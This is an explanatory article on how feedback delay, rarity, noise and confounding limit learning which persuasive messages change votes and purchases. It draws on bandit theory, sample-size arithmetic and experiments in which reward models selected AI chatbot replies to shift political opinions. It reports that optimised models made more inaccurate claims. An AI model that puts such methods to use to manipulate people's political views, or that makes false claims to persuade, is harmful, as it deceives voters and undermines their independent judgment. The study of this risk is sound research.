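# Feedback delay between persuasive messages and consequential behaviour such as voting and buying

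## The outcomes persuaders want and the ones they can measure

Feedback delay is the time between a persuasive message and its observable result. A click on an advertisement comes within seconds, but a vote may come months later, and a decision to invest or change a law may take years. The delay matters because persuaders who improve their messages by trial and error can learn only from results they already have. It has become more important with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers improve these models partly by having them attempt a task many times and scoring the attempts, and it is unclear what could serve as the score when the task is to change how someone votes.

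Political campaigns already use such chatbots. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, sent voters 23,000 texts ahead of the November 2026 election. About 400 recipients (1.7%) had a conversation with his campaign's AI agent. Parsi's team receives every chat, with a summary and a score for how closely the voter agrees with the campaign. Convos, a company that runs such agents, scores voters from 0 (despises the candidate) to 100 (ready to work on the campaign).

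Suppose a voter exchanges texts with such an agent in September. A minute after the last text, a survey asks her to rate the candidate from 0 to 100, and she answers 60. The campaign gets this rating immediately. In November she casts a secret ballot. After the election the campaign can look up whether she voted and read her precinct's totals, but it has no record of her choice. Her vote is the consequential behaviour, the act the persuader ultimately wants. Her rating is a proxy outcome, a quick measurement that stands in for the vote. The score that Convos computes is a less direct proxy than her rating, because software infers it from what she wrote.

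### From an opinion to an election result

A persuader might try to measure several outcomes between the conversation and the election result. They differ in when and how often they become visible, and to whom.

| Step | Example | When | Who can observe it | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion | A rating of the candidate | Within minutes | Whoever runs the survey | Whenever people agree to answer |
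| Intention | A stated plan to vote, or a sum the person would give | Within minutes | Whoever runs the survey | Whenever people agree to answer |
| Cheap act | A reply, a click, a small donation | Seconds to days | The campaign, charity or platform | Many times a day for a large sender |
| Costly act | A vote, a house purchase, an investment | Weeks to years | The seller or broker; for a vote, officials record turnout only | Once per election, or a few times in a life |
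| Collective result | The winner of a seat, the passage of a law | After the count or the decision | Everyone | Once per contest |

Most experiments on AI persuasion measure only the outcome in the first row. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, for instance, ChatGPT tried to talk people out of misconceptions about economics. After three replies from each side, participants answered the same question as before the conversation, and that answer was the outcome. Some studies measure an even weaker outcome, whether people find a message persuasive. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* warns against treating such ratings as persuasion. People often like the messages that persuade them, but a message they like better does not necessarily change their attitudes.

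Researchers can measure intentions in the same session as opinions. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* examined AI-written political messages that matched or did not match the reader's ideology. Participants rated matching messages as more persuasive and said they would donate more to the politicians who used them. A participant one standard deviation more liberal than another said they would give about $2 more out of $100 to a politician with liberal messages. The agreement between the two measures is some reassurance about the ratings, but participants only reported what they would give.

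Acts that take little effort, such as replying to a text, are the first outcomes a campaign can record without a survey. In KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026), Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, a firm that builds texting agents, estimated that 5–10% of people respond to a text and that 10–20% of those go on to exchange ten or more. Together, these ranges imply that 0.5–2% of recipients exchange that many, which agrees with his other figure of 20,000 to 30,000 conversations from two and a half million texts, or about one per hundred. Campaigns already use voters' replies to shape later messages, but they learn mainly which issues voters raise and who is willing to talk, and a person who texts for an hour can still vote for the other side.

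### Four defects of the later outcomes

People who say persuasion has "slow feedback" often mean several problems at once, and fixing one may not help with another.

Delay itself limits how many times persuaders can learn from results and adjust. A campaign might learn something from a million voters in November, but it learns it all on one day, when the race is over. By the next election the candidates have changed, and the medium may have too. Jessica Alter, co-founder of the Democratic-aligned group Tech for Campaigns, told KERA News that political texting worked until campaigns overused it. A lesson drawn from last cycle's texts may therefore not apply to the next campaign.

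An outcome is sparse when it occurs, or is observed, so rarely that a persuader learns little about it from one message. More than 98% of the Parsi campaign's texts led to no conversation. A persuader who wants a general to defect or a finance minister to sign a contract may have only one target and one attempt. To overcome sparsity, the persuader needs more cases, not just more time, and the number needed rises steeply as the effect gets smaller.

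Confounding, the mixing of a message's effect with other causes of the same behaviour, is another problem. A voter in Cleveland told KERA News that she received as many as five political texts a day. If she voted in November, any of them might have contributed, or none. Comparing people who chatted with the agent to people who ignored it adds more confounding, because the two groups differed before the first text arrived. The 400 West Virginians who conversed with Parsi's agent probably cared more about politics than the thousands who did not, and more of them might have voted anyway.

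Persuaders also cannot observe some individual outcomes, however long they wait. Votes are the standard example. Because ballots are secret, researchers must rely on turnout records, precinct totals and voters' own reports. The same problem arises with closed meetings, where an official may argue for a briefing's conclusion without ever mentioning where the argument came from.

An outcome can have some of these four defects without the others. Buying a house is slow and rare, but it leaves a public record. Supermarket sales are fast, frequent and visible to the seller, but they are still confounded because the shopper may have meant to buy the item before seeing any advertisement. A vote in a general election has all four defects to some degree.

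### Treatment effects and percentage points

Researchers deal with confounding by letting chance decide who gets a message. With enough people, the group that receives it and the control group that does not will be alike on average in age, partisanship, interest in politics and everything else that came before. News, rival texts and family arguments then reach both groups alike. They still make the results noisier, but they no longer favour one group over the other. The treatment effect is the difference that remains:

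treatment effect = average outcome in the message group − average outcome in the control group

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, used this measure in three experiments with 19 language models and 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with a position before and after a conversation. The institute compared their average final opinion with that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

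When the outcome is an action that people either take or do not take, researchers give the effect in percentage points. Suppose a study has 1,000 people in each group, and 520 people in the message group vote for the candidate, compared with 500 in the control group. The shares are 52% and 50%, so the effect is 2 percentage points. The same 20 votes are a 4% gain in relative terms, which sounds larger. Researchers can measure the effect for the group but cannot identify the 20 people, because no one can observe how the same voter would have acted without the message.

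An average rise of 4 points on a 100-point rating scale could mean that everyone warmed slightly to the candidate, or that a tenth of the group rose by 40 points while the rest did not move. These two cases may have quite different consequences on election day, because someone who goes from 30 to 70 may well have changed sides, while someone who goes from 10 to 14 is still an opponent.

### Rewards, and why quick checks help

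A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing. Post-training then trains it further towards a goal the developer chooses. In one common method, reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer and a person or program scores it with a number called the reward. Training then adjusts the model to make highly rewarded answers more likely, and the cycle repeats many thousands of times. For a mathematics problem, the reward can be 1 if the final answer matches the answer key and 0 otherwise. For code, the reward can come from running a set of tests.

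Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, a 2025 essay, turned this into a general claim. Some tasks take far longer to do than to check, a sudoku being a familiar case. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a result is to check, the easier it is to train an AI system to produce it. He lists five properties that help:

1. people agree on what a good solution is;
2. a check takes seconds;
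3. many checks can run at once;
4. the check tracks the real quality of the solution closely;
5. solutions can be ranked by degree, which pass-or-fail tasks can imitate by averaging over many attempts.

He also observes that preparation can make checking easier. Once somebody has written the answer key or the test cases, each check takes almost no effort.

A rating taken a minute after a chat does fairly well on this list. It arrives in minutes, thousands of people can give one on the same day, and a 0–100 scale allows ranking. It does worse on the fourth property, because one person's rating is noisy and may be a poor guide to that person's vote. The vote itself comes too late, and researchers can't see how an individual voted. Another of Wei's examples, a new diet, is similar: anyone can propose one in a sentence, but testing it on a population would take years. Tasks like these, which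 have no quick, cheap and reliable check of success, are hard-to-verify tasks.

Wei offers the law as a rule of thumb. He argues that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, and that most of them are easy to check. But he adds that benchmarks without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. This leaves a gap in his evidence, because the record contains few hard-to-verify tasks on which AI could have succeeded or failed.

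Kim's *rethinking verifiability* distinguishes problems that a system can check as it works on them, such as coding problems that come with tests, from problems like those in competition mathematics, where checking depends on someone who has the true answers to a stock of related problems. A campaign that has kept records of how earlier voters responded is closer to the mathematics case. Its records are like a noisy answer key for past conversations, and they may not apply to the next voter.

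Developers can use such records to train a reward model, which predicts from a message what its recipients will do or answer afterwards. The trained model can score a new draft in a fraction of a second, whereas the outcome itself might take months to observe. Developers may use the scores to pick the best of several drafts, or as the reward when they train another model. Researchers have built reward models of this kind for persuasion. A reward model cannot add information that the records lack, so one trained on ratings given a minute after a chat predicts only those immediate ratings.

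### The dispute about training for persuasion

People disagree about whether these difficulties will keep AI systems from becoming exceptionally persuasive, and much of the debate takes place on internet forums about AI risk. One argument is that developers cannot improve persuasion step by step in post-training because they have no scalable way to measure how persuasive a response was, and social-media reach and similar figures are no substitute. Another writer accepts that reinforcement learning could improve persuasion, but expects superhuman mathematics and programming well before superhuman persuasion because the feedback loop for persuasion is long. A third objection is that language models get almost no practice at influencing live people, and to provide it a developer would have to hire a great many people or find a cheaper substitute, such as other AI systems playing the listener.

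Beth Barnes's 2021 essay *Risks from AI persuasion* suggests that a developer could run randomised comparisons of advertisements or short interactions, or pay people to chat with a system and report their opinions afterwards. Barnes calculates that at $20 an hour, $100 million would buy five million hours, enough for 30 million ten-minute conversations. Published experiments are much smaller. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, describes four in which AI systems persuaded more reliably than expert humans. These involved 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, and Barnes's budget would pay for roughly 1,600 times as many conversations.

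People on this side can also point to the UK AI Security Institute's experiments, in which post-training mattered more to persuasion than model size. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that training cannot improve persuasion at all, if persuasion means a change in the opinions people report after a chat. The results Clark describes are less direct evidence, because they compare AI with humans today, and AI systems might be highly skilled because of general ability and broad knowledge, without any practice in persuading people.

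Companies that run chatbots have another possible source of data in their chat logs. Some users say at the start that they are open to changing their minds, and a few later write that the chatbot has convinced them, which a developer could count as a success. The talk *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans* lists monitoring chat logs among the ways to study influence, alongside randomised trials with people and automated tests on simulated users, which are currently the most common method because evaluators can run them regularly. Logs record real conversations, but people who announce that they are open to persuasion are an unusual group, and without a control group the chatbot's effect is again confounded with other influences.

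The disagreement is partly about which step of the sequence "persuasion" refers to. Barnes, who thinks a training signal is easy to get, concedes that a question asked straight after the conversation is a poor reward, because it captures a short-term effect and people do not always believe what they say they believe. Data on lasting changes that affect what people do are harder to collect. She argues that developers can run follow-up surveys and watch how users behave over longer periods, and that training on opinions several days later is still much easier than training AI to act in the world over months. Even so, she gave a 15% chance that "highly competent persuasion" would arrive a year or more before AI capable of long-range strategic planning, and called her numbers "very made-up". By "highly competent persuasion" she meant that about half of the people who talk to an AI system would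 come to trust it above their other sources for at least a few days.

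## How delay, rarity and noise limit learning from outcomes

If developers trained on opinions reported several days after a conversation, as Barnes suggests, each result would arrive later but be more meaningful. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends partly on how much the delay itself hinders learning. Computer scientists study this with bandit problems, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler faces several machines with unknown average payouts and must repeatedly choose which to play. Each play earns something and also gives information about that machine. A campaign with ten versions of a text message faces the same problem, because each time it tests a weak version it gives up a chance to send a strong one.

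Researchers score a strategy by its regret, the reward the gambler would have earned by always playing the best machine minus what the gambler actually earned. If the best text gets replies from 5% of people, and a campaign sends 1,000 people a version that gets replies from 4%, the campaign's expected regret is 10 replies.

### What delay costs when nothing else is wrong

Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) added a delay to this problem in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*. The learner picks an option at every step, and the result arrives some steps later with a time stamp showing which pick it belongs to. In their stochastic case, each option's average payout stays fixed and the results are independent draws.

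Their method wraps an ordinary bandit algorithm in a second program, which keeps a queue of results for each option. When the ordinary algorithm asks for an option, the wrapper hands over a stored result if the queue has one. If the queue is empty, it keeps playing that option until a result arrives. The ordinary algorithm therefore runs as if there were no delay, and the only cost is the extra plays made while waiting:

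regret with delay ≤ regret without delay + sum over options of (gap to the best option × largest number of results outstanding)

Suppose a campaign has two versions of a text, with reply rates of 5% and 4%, and sends 1,000 texts a day, waiting three days for each result. It is never waiting for more than 3,000 results, so it loses at most about 30 replies (1% of 3,000) because of the delay. This loss occurs only once, whether the campaign sends a hundred thousand texts or ten million.

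Later work finds the same pattern in more complex problems. *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay* (2026) covers options described by features, such as the topic and tone of a text, so a result for one text helps predict results for others. Delay still adds a separate term, which is proportional to the largest average delay and does not grow with the number of features. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025) also adds a separate delay term to the usual stochastic bound.

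Delay does more harm when the world changes. In the adversarial case, researchers assume nothing about how rewards arise, as if an opponent chose them. Joulani and colleagues handle this case by running several copies of an ordinary algorithm, each of which waits for its own result before acting again. A constant delay of 99 steps requires 100 copies, so each copy learns from only a hundredth of the data. If regret without delay grows with the square root of the number of steps, as it typically does, the bound on regret becomes ten times larger. Joulani and colleagues believed that this contrast with the stable case was qualitatively right, but for bandits they could not prove that no better algorithm exists. *Lipschitz Bandits with Arbitrary Feedback Delays* (2026), which allows a continuous range of options and adversarial rewards, gives a regret bound with an extra term that grows with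 the square root of the delay summed over all picks. Under a constant delay, that term keeps growing as long as learning continues. Political texting probably falls between the two cases, since voters' reactions are fairly stable within a week but may not be from one election to the next.

These formulas measure delay by the number of decisions made before the results arrive, so calendar time matters only through its effect on that number. A three-day delay is short for a campaign that sends texts for months. But if the campaign's only feedback is the election result, it sends every text before any feedback arrives, and the delay term covers the whole campaign.

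The theory also assumes that results eventually arrive and that the learner can match each one to a choice. Advertisers often cannot tell whether a sale is delayed or will never happen. *Adversarial Bandits with Multi-User Delayed Feedback* (2023) describes a model by Vernade and colleagues for such partly observed results. The model assumes that the learner knows how long delays tend to be. When ballots are secret, the learner never observes how an individual voted.

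### Many trials at once, few rounds in a row

A persuader who must wait for results can still run many trials in parallel. *Batched Dueling Bandits* (2022) defines the batched version of the bandit problem as one in which the learner commits to a round of actions and sees the results only when the round is over. How many rounds does the learner need to do nearly as well as someone who sees each result immediately?

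Gao, Han and colleagues answered this for a fixed set of options in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (2019). Their procedure tries all the options equally often in the first round, drops those that are clearly worse than the best one so far, and repeats this with the remaining options. In the last round it uses only the option with the best average. With T people and M rounds, worst-case regret grows as T raised to the power 1/(2 − 2^(1−M)), apart from factors for the number of options and others that grow slowly. The table is an illustrative calculation for a million people that leaves those factors out, so only the ratios between its rows are meaningful.

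| Rounds | Power of T | Relative size of regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 4/7 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 8/15 | 1,600 |
| A result after every person | 1/2 | 1,000 |

Most of the benefit comes from the second round. With two rounds, the campaign tests its texts on roughly the first 10,000 people and sends the winner to the other 990,000. Gao and colleagues prove that on the order of log log T rounds are necessary and sufficient to match the worst-case performance of a fully adaptive strategy. For a million people, log log T is less than 3. They also consider a stricter standard, under which a strategy must do especially well when one option is clearly best. Meeting it takes up to about log T rounds, or 14 for a million people. *The Adaptivity Barrier in Batched Nonparametric Bandits* (2025) also arrives at log log T when the best option can vary with a person's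 characteristics.

Delay is a modest obstacle for a persuader who only has to choose from a fixed set of messages. It matters more in post-training, because the model writes new messages after each update, and what it writes depends on which earlier messages scored well. A million parallel trials can identify the best of today's messages very accurately, but they cannot test messages that the model would write only after learning from the results. A thousand successive rounds would take less than three years with daily results, but 2,000 years if each round had to wait for an election to the US House of Representatives, held every two years.

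### How many people a noisy outcome requires

Noise is a separate problem from delay, and it would remain if every result arrived instantly. Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-squared over D-squared*, offers a rule for the number of people a study needs:

n ≈ 16σ² / δ²

Here n is the number of people in each group, and δ is the treatment effect the study should be able to detect. The standard deviation σ measures how widely the outcome varies from person to person. The rule applies to a test with a 5% chance of reporting an effect when there is none and an 80% chance, called its power, of detecting a real effect of size δ.

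The average outcome of n people has variance σ²/n across samples. The difference between two such averages has variance 2σ²/n, so its standard error, or typical chance error, is σ√(2/n). An observed difference is significant at the 5% level when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For 80% of studies to pass that threshold, the true effect δ must be another 0.84 standard errors above it, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. So δ = 2.80 × σ√(2/n). Solving for n gives 15.7σ²/δ², and Lehr's rule rounds the 15.7 to 16.

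Because the effect is squared, a study needs four times as many people to detect an effect half as large. For an outcome that either happens or does not, σ² is p(1 − p), where p is the share of people for whom it happens.

Researchers can reduce the noise by asking the same question before the message as well as after it. *The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes* (Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon, 2017) shows that if the earlier and later answers have correlation r, the required sample shrinks to 1 − r² of its original size. In the paper's canvassing experiment, a single question had a correlation of about 0.5 between surveys, which reduces the required sample by about a quarter. An index of several questions reached 0.9, which reduces it by 81%.

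The following figures are illustrative. They treat each view of an advertisement as a separate person.

| Outcome | Effect to detect | Needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion on a 0–100 scale, σ = 30, correlation with earlier answer 0.85 | 1 point | 4,000 people |
| Vote share near 50% | 1 percentage point | 40,000 people |
| Click rate of 1% | 6.7% relative lift | 350,000 views |
| Purchase rate of 0.02% | 6.7% relative lift | 18 million views |

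Much of the opinion measure's advantage comes from the earlier answer, without which it would need 14,400 people. Researchers cannot look up how someone voted last time, and other records are a poor replacement. Broockman and colleagues cite a study in which commercial scores and administrative data explained only 0.5% of the variation in people's stated choice for president. Adjusting for those data reduces the required sample by just 0.5%.

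The last two rows of the table show the effect of rarity. For rare events, the formula is close to 16 divided by (relative lift² × p), so detecting the same relative lift in an event that is 50 times rarer takes 50 times as many views. Each group needs about 3,500 events to detect a 6.7% lift, whether the events are clicks or purchases. A developer who trains an advertising model on clicks rather than purchases can collect that many events with a fiftieth of the audience.

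Large advertisers sometimes have big enough audiences. *What is the value of experimentation & measurement?* (2019) reports on 184 marketing experiments that averaged more than five million people each and produced a mean relative increase of 19.9% in conversion rates. A conversion is the act an advertiser pays for, usually a purchase or a sign-up. To detect a lift that large in a purchase rate of 0.02%, each group would need only about two million people. A shop with millions of customers can therefore overcome sparsity with a large enough experiment, but too few generals defect for anyone ever to count 3,500 cases.

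### Effects that fade or reach few people

A treatment effect usually shrinks over time. Persistence is the share of the immediate effect that remains at a later measurement. If persistence is 15%, the required sample grows by a factor of 1/0.15², or about 44. The opinion study in the table would then need nearly 180,000 people per group instead of 4,000. This assumes that people's first answers predict their later ones just as well after the wait. If the correlation between those answers also fell from 0.85 to 0.70, the study would need about 326,000 people per group. A developer who follows Barnes and collects opinions several days later would need these larger samples.

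The same arithmetic applies when a message reaches only some of the people a campaign targets. Broockman and colleagues consider canvassers who speak to 20% of the voters assigned to them and change the outcome by 5 percentage points among those they reach. Across the whole group the effect is only 1 point, and detecting it takes about 80,000 survey responses. If the canvassers reached everyone, 3,200 responses would be enough. At $3 per attempted visit and $5 per survey, the cost would fall from $520,000 to $20,800.

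Researchers can recover much of this loss by giving the control group a placebo, such as a conversation on an unrelated topic. In Broockman and colleagues' experiment, canvassers talked to the placebo group about recycling. Researchers could then compare the two groups using only the people who answered the door.

A texting campaign could use the same design. The Parsi campaign's agent had about 400 conversations. Suppose the campaign had instead given half of those people an unrelated chat and then looked up who voted. Rearranging Lehr's formula gives the smallest detectable effect as 4σ/√n, which is 14 percentage points with 200 people in each group and turnout near 50%. The campaign would probably miss a smaller effect, even one large enough to decide many elections.

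### Why random assignment does not remove noise

Random assignment removes confounding, but people within each group still differ from one another, and those differences are part of σ. In the earlier example of 52% against 50% support, with 1,000 people in each group, the standard error of the 2-point difference is about 2.2 points. If the message had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 2 points in either direction more than a third of the time.

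Advertising gives the clearest evidence of how bad this can be, because sellers can often link advertisements to each customer's purchases. Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 large randomised experiments with American retailers and brokerages, most of which reached millions of customers. For the median experiment, the range of plausible returns on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide, which is wide enough to run from a substantial loss to a substantial profit. An earlier version, *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013), explains why with a typical retail campaign. Average sales are $7 per person with a standard deviation of $75, because most people buy nothing and a few spend a lot. The campaign costs 14 cents per person and must raise sales by 35 cents per person to return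 25% on that cost.

Lehr's formula gives a required sample of about 735,000 people per group for this effect. Lewis and Rao calculate that a test on 200,000 people in total would miss it 74% of the time. With 100,000 people per group, the standard error is about 34 cents, and a result must exceed 55 cents to count as statistically significant at the threshold they use. Every test that detected the effect would therefore overstate the true 35 cents by more than half. A persuader who runs many small tests and keeps the winners will end up with messages whose measured effects are exaggerated.

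Companies might try to avoid experiments by comparing customers who saw an advertisement with customers who did not. This brings back confounding, which can bias the estimate by much more than the advertisement's effect. Lewis and Rao describe an advertisement that costs half a cent to show, for a product that earns $30 per sale, so it pays for itself if it persuades one viewer in 6,000. They say that if the people targeted were already 10% more likely to buy, the bias would be 600 times the advertisement's effect. That number is right only if "10%" means 10 percentage points. A 10% relative increase on a purchase rate of 1% gives a bias 6 times the effect, which still makes the comparison useless.

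Persuaders can reduce noise with larger samples or better predictions of what people would have done anyway. They can also use stronger messages, although advertising effects are small by nature. *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* (2019) compares advertising to "a feather in a strong wind" and a product's price to a hammer.

### Dividing credit among many messages

Suppose a campaign's agent sends a voter ten messages over the autumn, and she votes in November. There is one outcome for all ten messages. If the campaign randomized only who received the sequence, it can estimate their combined effect but cannot tell which messages mattered. This is known as the credit assignment problem.

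The campaign can do better by tossing a coin for each voter and each message to decide whether to send it. Half the voters then receive any given message and half do not, with every mixture of the other messages in both groups, so the campaign can use the same voters for all ten comparisons. But each message has a smaller effect than the whole sequence. If the ten together raise the vote share by 1 percentage point and contribute equally, each adds 0.1 points. Detecting an effect that small requires four million people per group, 100 times as many as detecting the effect of the whole sequence.

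One message's effect may also depend on another, as when the seventh works only on people who read the third. To detect this, the campaign has to compare the seventh message's effect between people who got the third and people who didn't. Detecting such a difference takes about four times as many people as detecting a single message's effect of the same size. Ten messages form 45 pairs and 1,024 possible combinations. In a live conversation, the agent's later replies also depend on what the person has said.

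*Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Delayed Feedback* (Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Mansour, 2020) studies delay in tasks with several decisions in a row. Under some conditions, regret grows with the square root of the sum of the number of attempts and the total delay, much as it does for single decisions. In the paper's model, however, the learner eventually finds out the losses from each attempt and the path it took. An agent that persuades by text knows which messages it sent, but not what each one contributed to the vote.

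No one can rerun the weeks before an election for the same voter with one message changed, so a campaign can't directly measure how that message affected that voter's behaviour. When a model solves mathematics problems, by contrast, a developer can restart it from the middle of a solution many times and measure how often each next step leads to a correct answer.

Other people's messages also make it harder to learn from outcomes. Lewis and Rao estimate that even an intense online campaign gets only about 2% of the attention a person gives to advertising. Randomisation still gives a valid estimate of the campaign's effect given everything else people saw. If a rival starts to answer the campaign's claims, that estimate may no longer hold.

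### Choosing the best message by a proxy

Persuaders can avoid much of this difficulty by choosing messages based on a proxy they can measure quickly. The benefit depends on how well a message's effect on the proxy predicts its effect on behaviour.

Suppose a developer has k messages whose true effects on behaviour follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. In this formula σ measures how much the messages differ from one another, and it has nothing to do with how much people differ. Let ρ be the correlation, across messages, between the measured effect on the proxy and the true effect on behaviour. If a message scores z standard deviations above average on the proxy, its expected effect on behaviour is ρσz above average. The developer picks the highest of k scores, so the expected gain over a message picked at random is:

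gain = ρ × σ × E[max of k]

E[max of k] is the average value of the largest of k draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.42 for k = 8. For example, suppose σ is 2 percentage points and ρ is 0.18, a weak correlation of the kind researchers can measure when an experiment records both opinions and actions.

| Messages compared | Gain by the proxy (ρ = 0.18) | Gain by behaviour itself (ρ = 1) |
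|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 points | 1.1 points |
| 8 | 0.5 points | 2.8 points |
| 100 | 0.9 points | 5.0 points |
| 1,000 | 1.2 points | 6.5 points |

Using the proxy to choose one of eight messages gains 0.5 of a possible 2.8 points. Even using it to choose from a thousand gains less than half as much as choosing from eight by behaviour. The message chosen from eight by the proxy also has about a 40% chance of being worse than average at changing behaviour. If the developer could rank the eight by their true effects on behaviour, that chance would be 1 in 256.

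Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, show that ρ has two parts. They studied 307 randomised tests on a large recommendation system and defined the quality of a proxy as the correlation between its measured effect and the true long-term effect:

ρ = true correlation / √(1 + noise variance / variance of the true proxy effects)

Suppose the true correlation, which a developer would find with unlimited data, is 0.5, and the messages' true effects on ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points. If the developer tests each message on 125 people against 125 controls, using the opinion scale from the sample-size table, the noise variance equals the variance of the true effects, and ρ falls to 0.35. With 1,000 people in each group, ρ is 0.47. Larger samples can bring it close to 0.5 but not above. Tripuraneni and colleagues conclude that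 the best proxy depends on the size of the experiment. In a small test, a steady measure is better even if it is less closely related to the goal, but as the test grows, it becomes practical to use a noisier measure that is closer to the goal.

Some companies estimate the later effect by multiplying the early one by a conversion factor. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which collects lessons from industry, describes this as the simplest kind of surrogate, meaning an early measurement used to infer a later effect. The factor can correct a forecast that is too high, but using the same factor for every message leaves their ranking unchanged and adds nothing to the gain.

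Noise also affects selection by behaviour. The 2.8 points assume that the developer knows each message's true effect exactly. If the developer could observe the votes of 1,250 people in each group, the gain would be about 2 points. With only 42 people in each group, it would fall to 0.5, no better than with the proxy. So even a small amount of data on the real outcome can be a better guide than a weak proxy, provided that the messages differ as much as assumed here. If their effects on votes had a standard deviation of only 0.2 points, matching a proxy with ρ = 0.18 would require about 4,200 people in each group.

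Selecting on a weak proxy can still produce larger total gains than selecting on the outcome itself, because the proxy can be measured more often. If a developer could gain 0.5 points every day by selecting on ratings, six days of selection would yield more than the 2.8 points available once per election. This requires each day's new messages to differ as much as the last, and the correlation to remain at 0.18. Repeated selection tends to weaken that correlation, because it favours any message that raises ratings, including one that briefly pleases people without affecting their votes.

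## Survey experiments on changed opinions and how long they last

Researchers have already tested whether a developer can select AI messages by the opinions people report minutes later. The main evidence comes from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which reports the UK AI Security Institute's experiments with 19 models and 707 political positions. Its headline figure of 76,977 participants is the number of responses. These came from 42,357 people, all UK adults who took paid surveys on the website Prolific.

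Participants gave each rating by answering three 0–100 questions and explained their first rating in writing. People in the control group chatted with a model about something else, such as cats or office work. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still collect their fee, but the average persuasive conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

### A reward model trained on changed opinions

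The first experiment gave the team a stock of conversations with a known result, which they used to build a reward model in four steps:

1. They took 56,283 conversations, each with the participant's opinion before and after.
2. They cut each conversation into partial ones: the first exchange, the first two, and so on.
3. They trained a copy of GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, to predict from a partial conversation how far the participant's opinion would move by the end. The copy also practised predicting the participant's next reply, whether they would give the last message a thumbs-up, and how they would rate the conversation. These extra exercises helped to stop it from merely memorising its examples.
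4. In the later experiments, the persuading model wrote 12 or 20 candidate replies whenever a participant sent a message. The reward model scored them all, and the software sent the one with the highest score.

Splitting the conversations into stages partly addresses the credit assignment problem. Each conversation still has only one outcome, but the reward model is trained on tens of thousands of conversations, with every stage labelled with its conversation's outcome, so it can learn which replies tend to come before a large change of opinion.

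A reward model can also learn misleading patterns from such data. Receptive people may prompt different replies from a chatbot and also change their opinions more, which would make those replies look more effective than they are. The later experiments avoid this problem because participants were randomly assigned to conversations with or without the reward model.

The table shows how much a conversation changed opinion, in points compared with the control group. Meta makes the Llama models, which anyone can download and retrain. The smaller one has 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and can run on a laptop. The other four are frontier models, the most capable that companies offered at the time.

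| Model | Without reward model | With reward model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 5.9 | 9.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 7.6 | 9.8 | 2.1 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 8.6 | 8.9 | 0.3 |
| Grok-3 | 9.1 | 9.7 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.5 | 11.8 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 11.8 | 12.7 | 1.0 |

The smallest model gained the most, about 51%, and became as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The average gain across both Llama models was 2.3 points. The figures for the frontier models come from the third experiment. Frontier models showed no gain in the second experiment, and their average gain across the two experiments was 0.6 points.

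Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues suggest that frontier models write more consistent replies, which gives the reward model less variation to select from. This fits the formula for selection by a proxy, where the gain is proportional to how much the candidates differ. Generating more candidates would help only a little, since the best of 20 draws from a normal distribution averages 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.63 for the best of 12. The team also had the reward model select among replies written under a single persuasion strategy, and they expect that selecting across strategies would work better.

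This experiment is good evidence that developers can optimise the quick signal cheaply. At the $20 an hour that Barnes assumed, 56,283 ten-minute conversations would cost less than $200,000. But the team optimised by choosing among drafts. They did not repeatedly update the persuading model using the scores and collect new conversations with the improved version, as a developer would with reinforcement learning. They did retrain the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, but that added only 0.3 points, which could easily be due to chance. It is not known whether repeated rounds would add up to a much larger effect.

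Ordinary post-training may matter more than training on persuasion. The two versions of GPT-4o in the table are probably the same size, yet the March 2025 version moved opinions 3.5 points further in a direct comparison. OpenAI has not published what it changed. If the gain was a by-product of training for other purposes, models could become more persuasive without any feedback on persuasion, fast or slow. OpenAI may also have trained the newer version on users' approval, which is a quick signal.

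The team also tried eight prompts. The best, which instructed the model to concentrate on facts and evidence, was 27% more persuasive than an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. The reward model similarly led the Llama models to make about one more checkable claim per conversation, and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points. The team estimate that the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training moved opinions by 15.9 points on average, and that 30% of their claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% across all conversations.

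The false claims themselves do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the team told the larger Llama model to invent evidence, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Still, a reward based on immediate opinion does not penalize a claim that the listener discovers is false a week later.

### Stated votes in three elections

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day, a measure closer to actual voting than a policy rating. They randomly assigned participants to talk with a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American presidential election, the 2025 Canadian federal election or the 2025 Polish presidential election.

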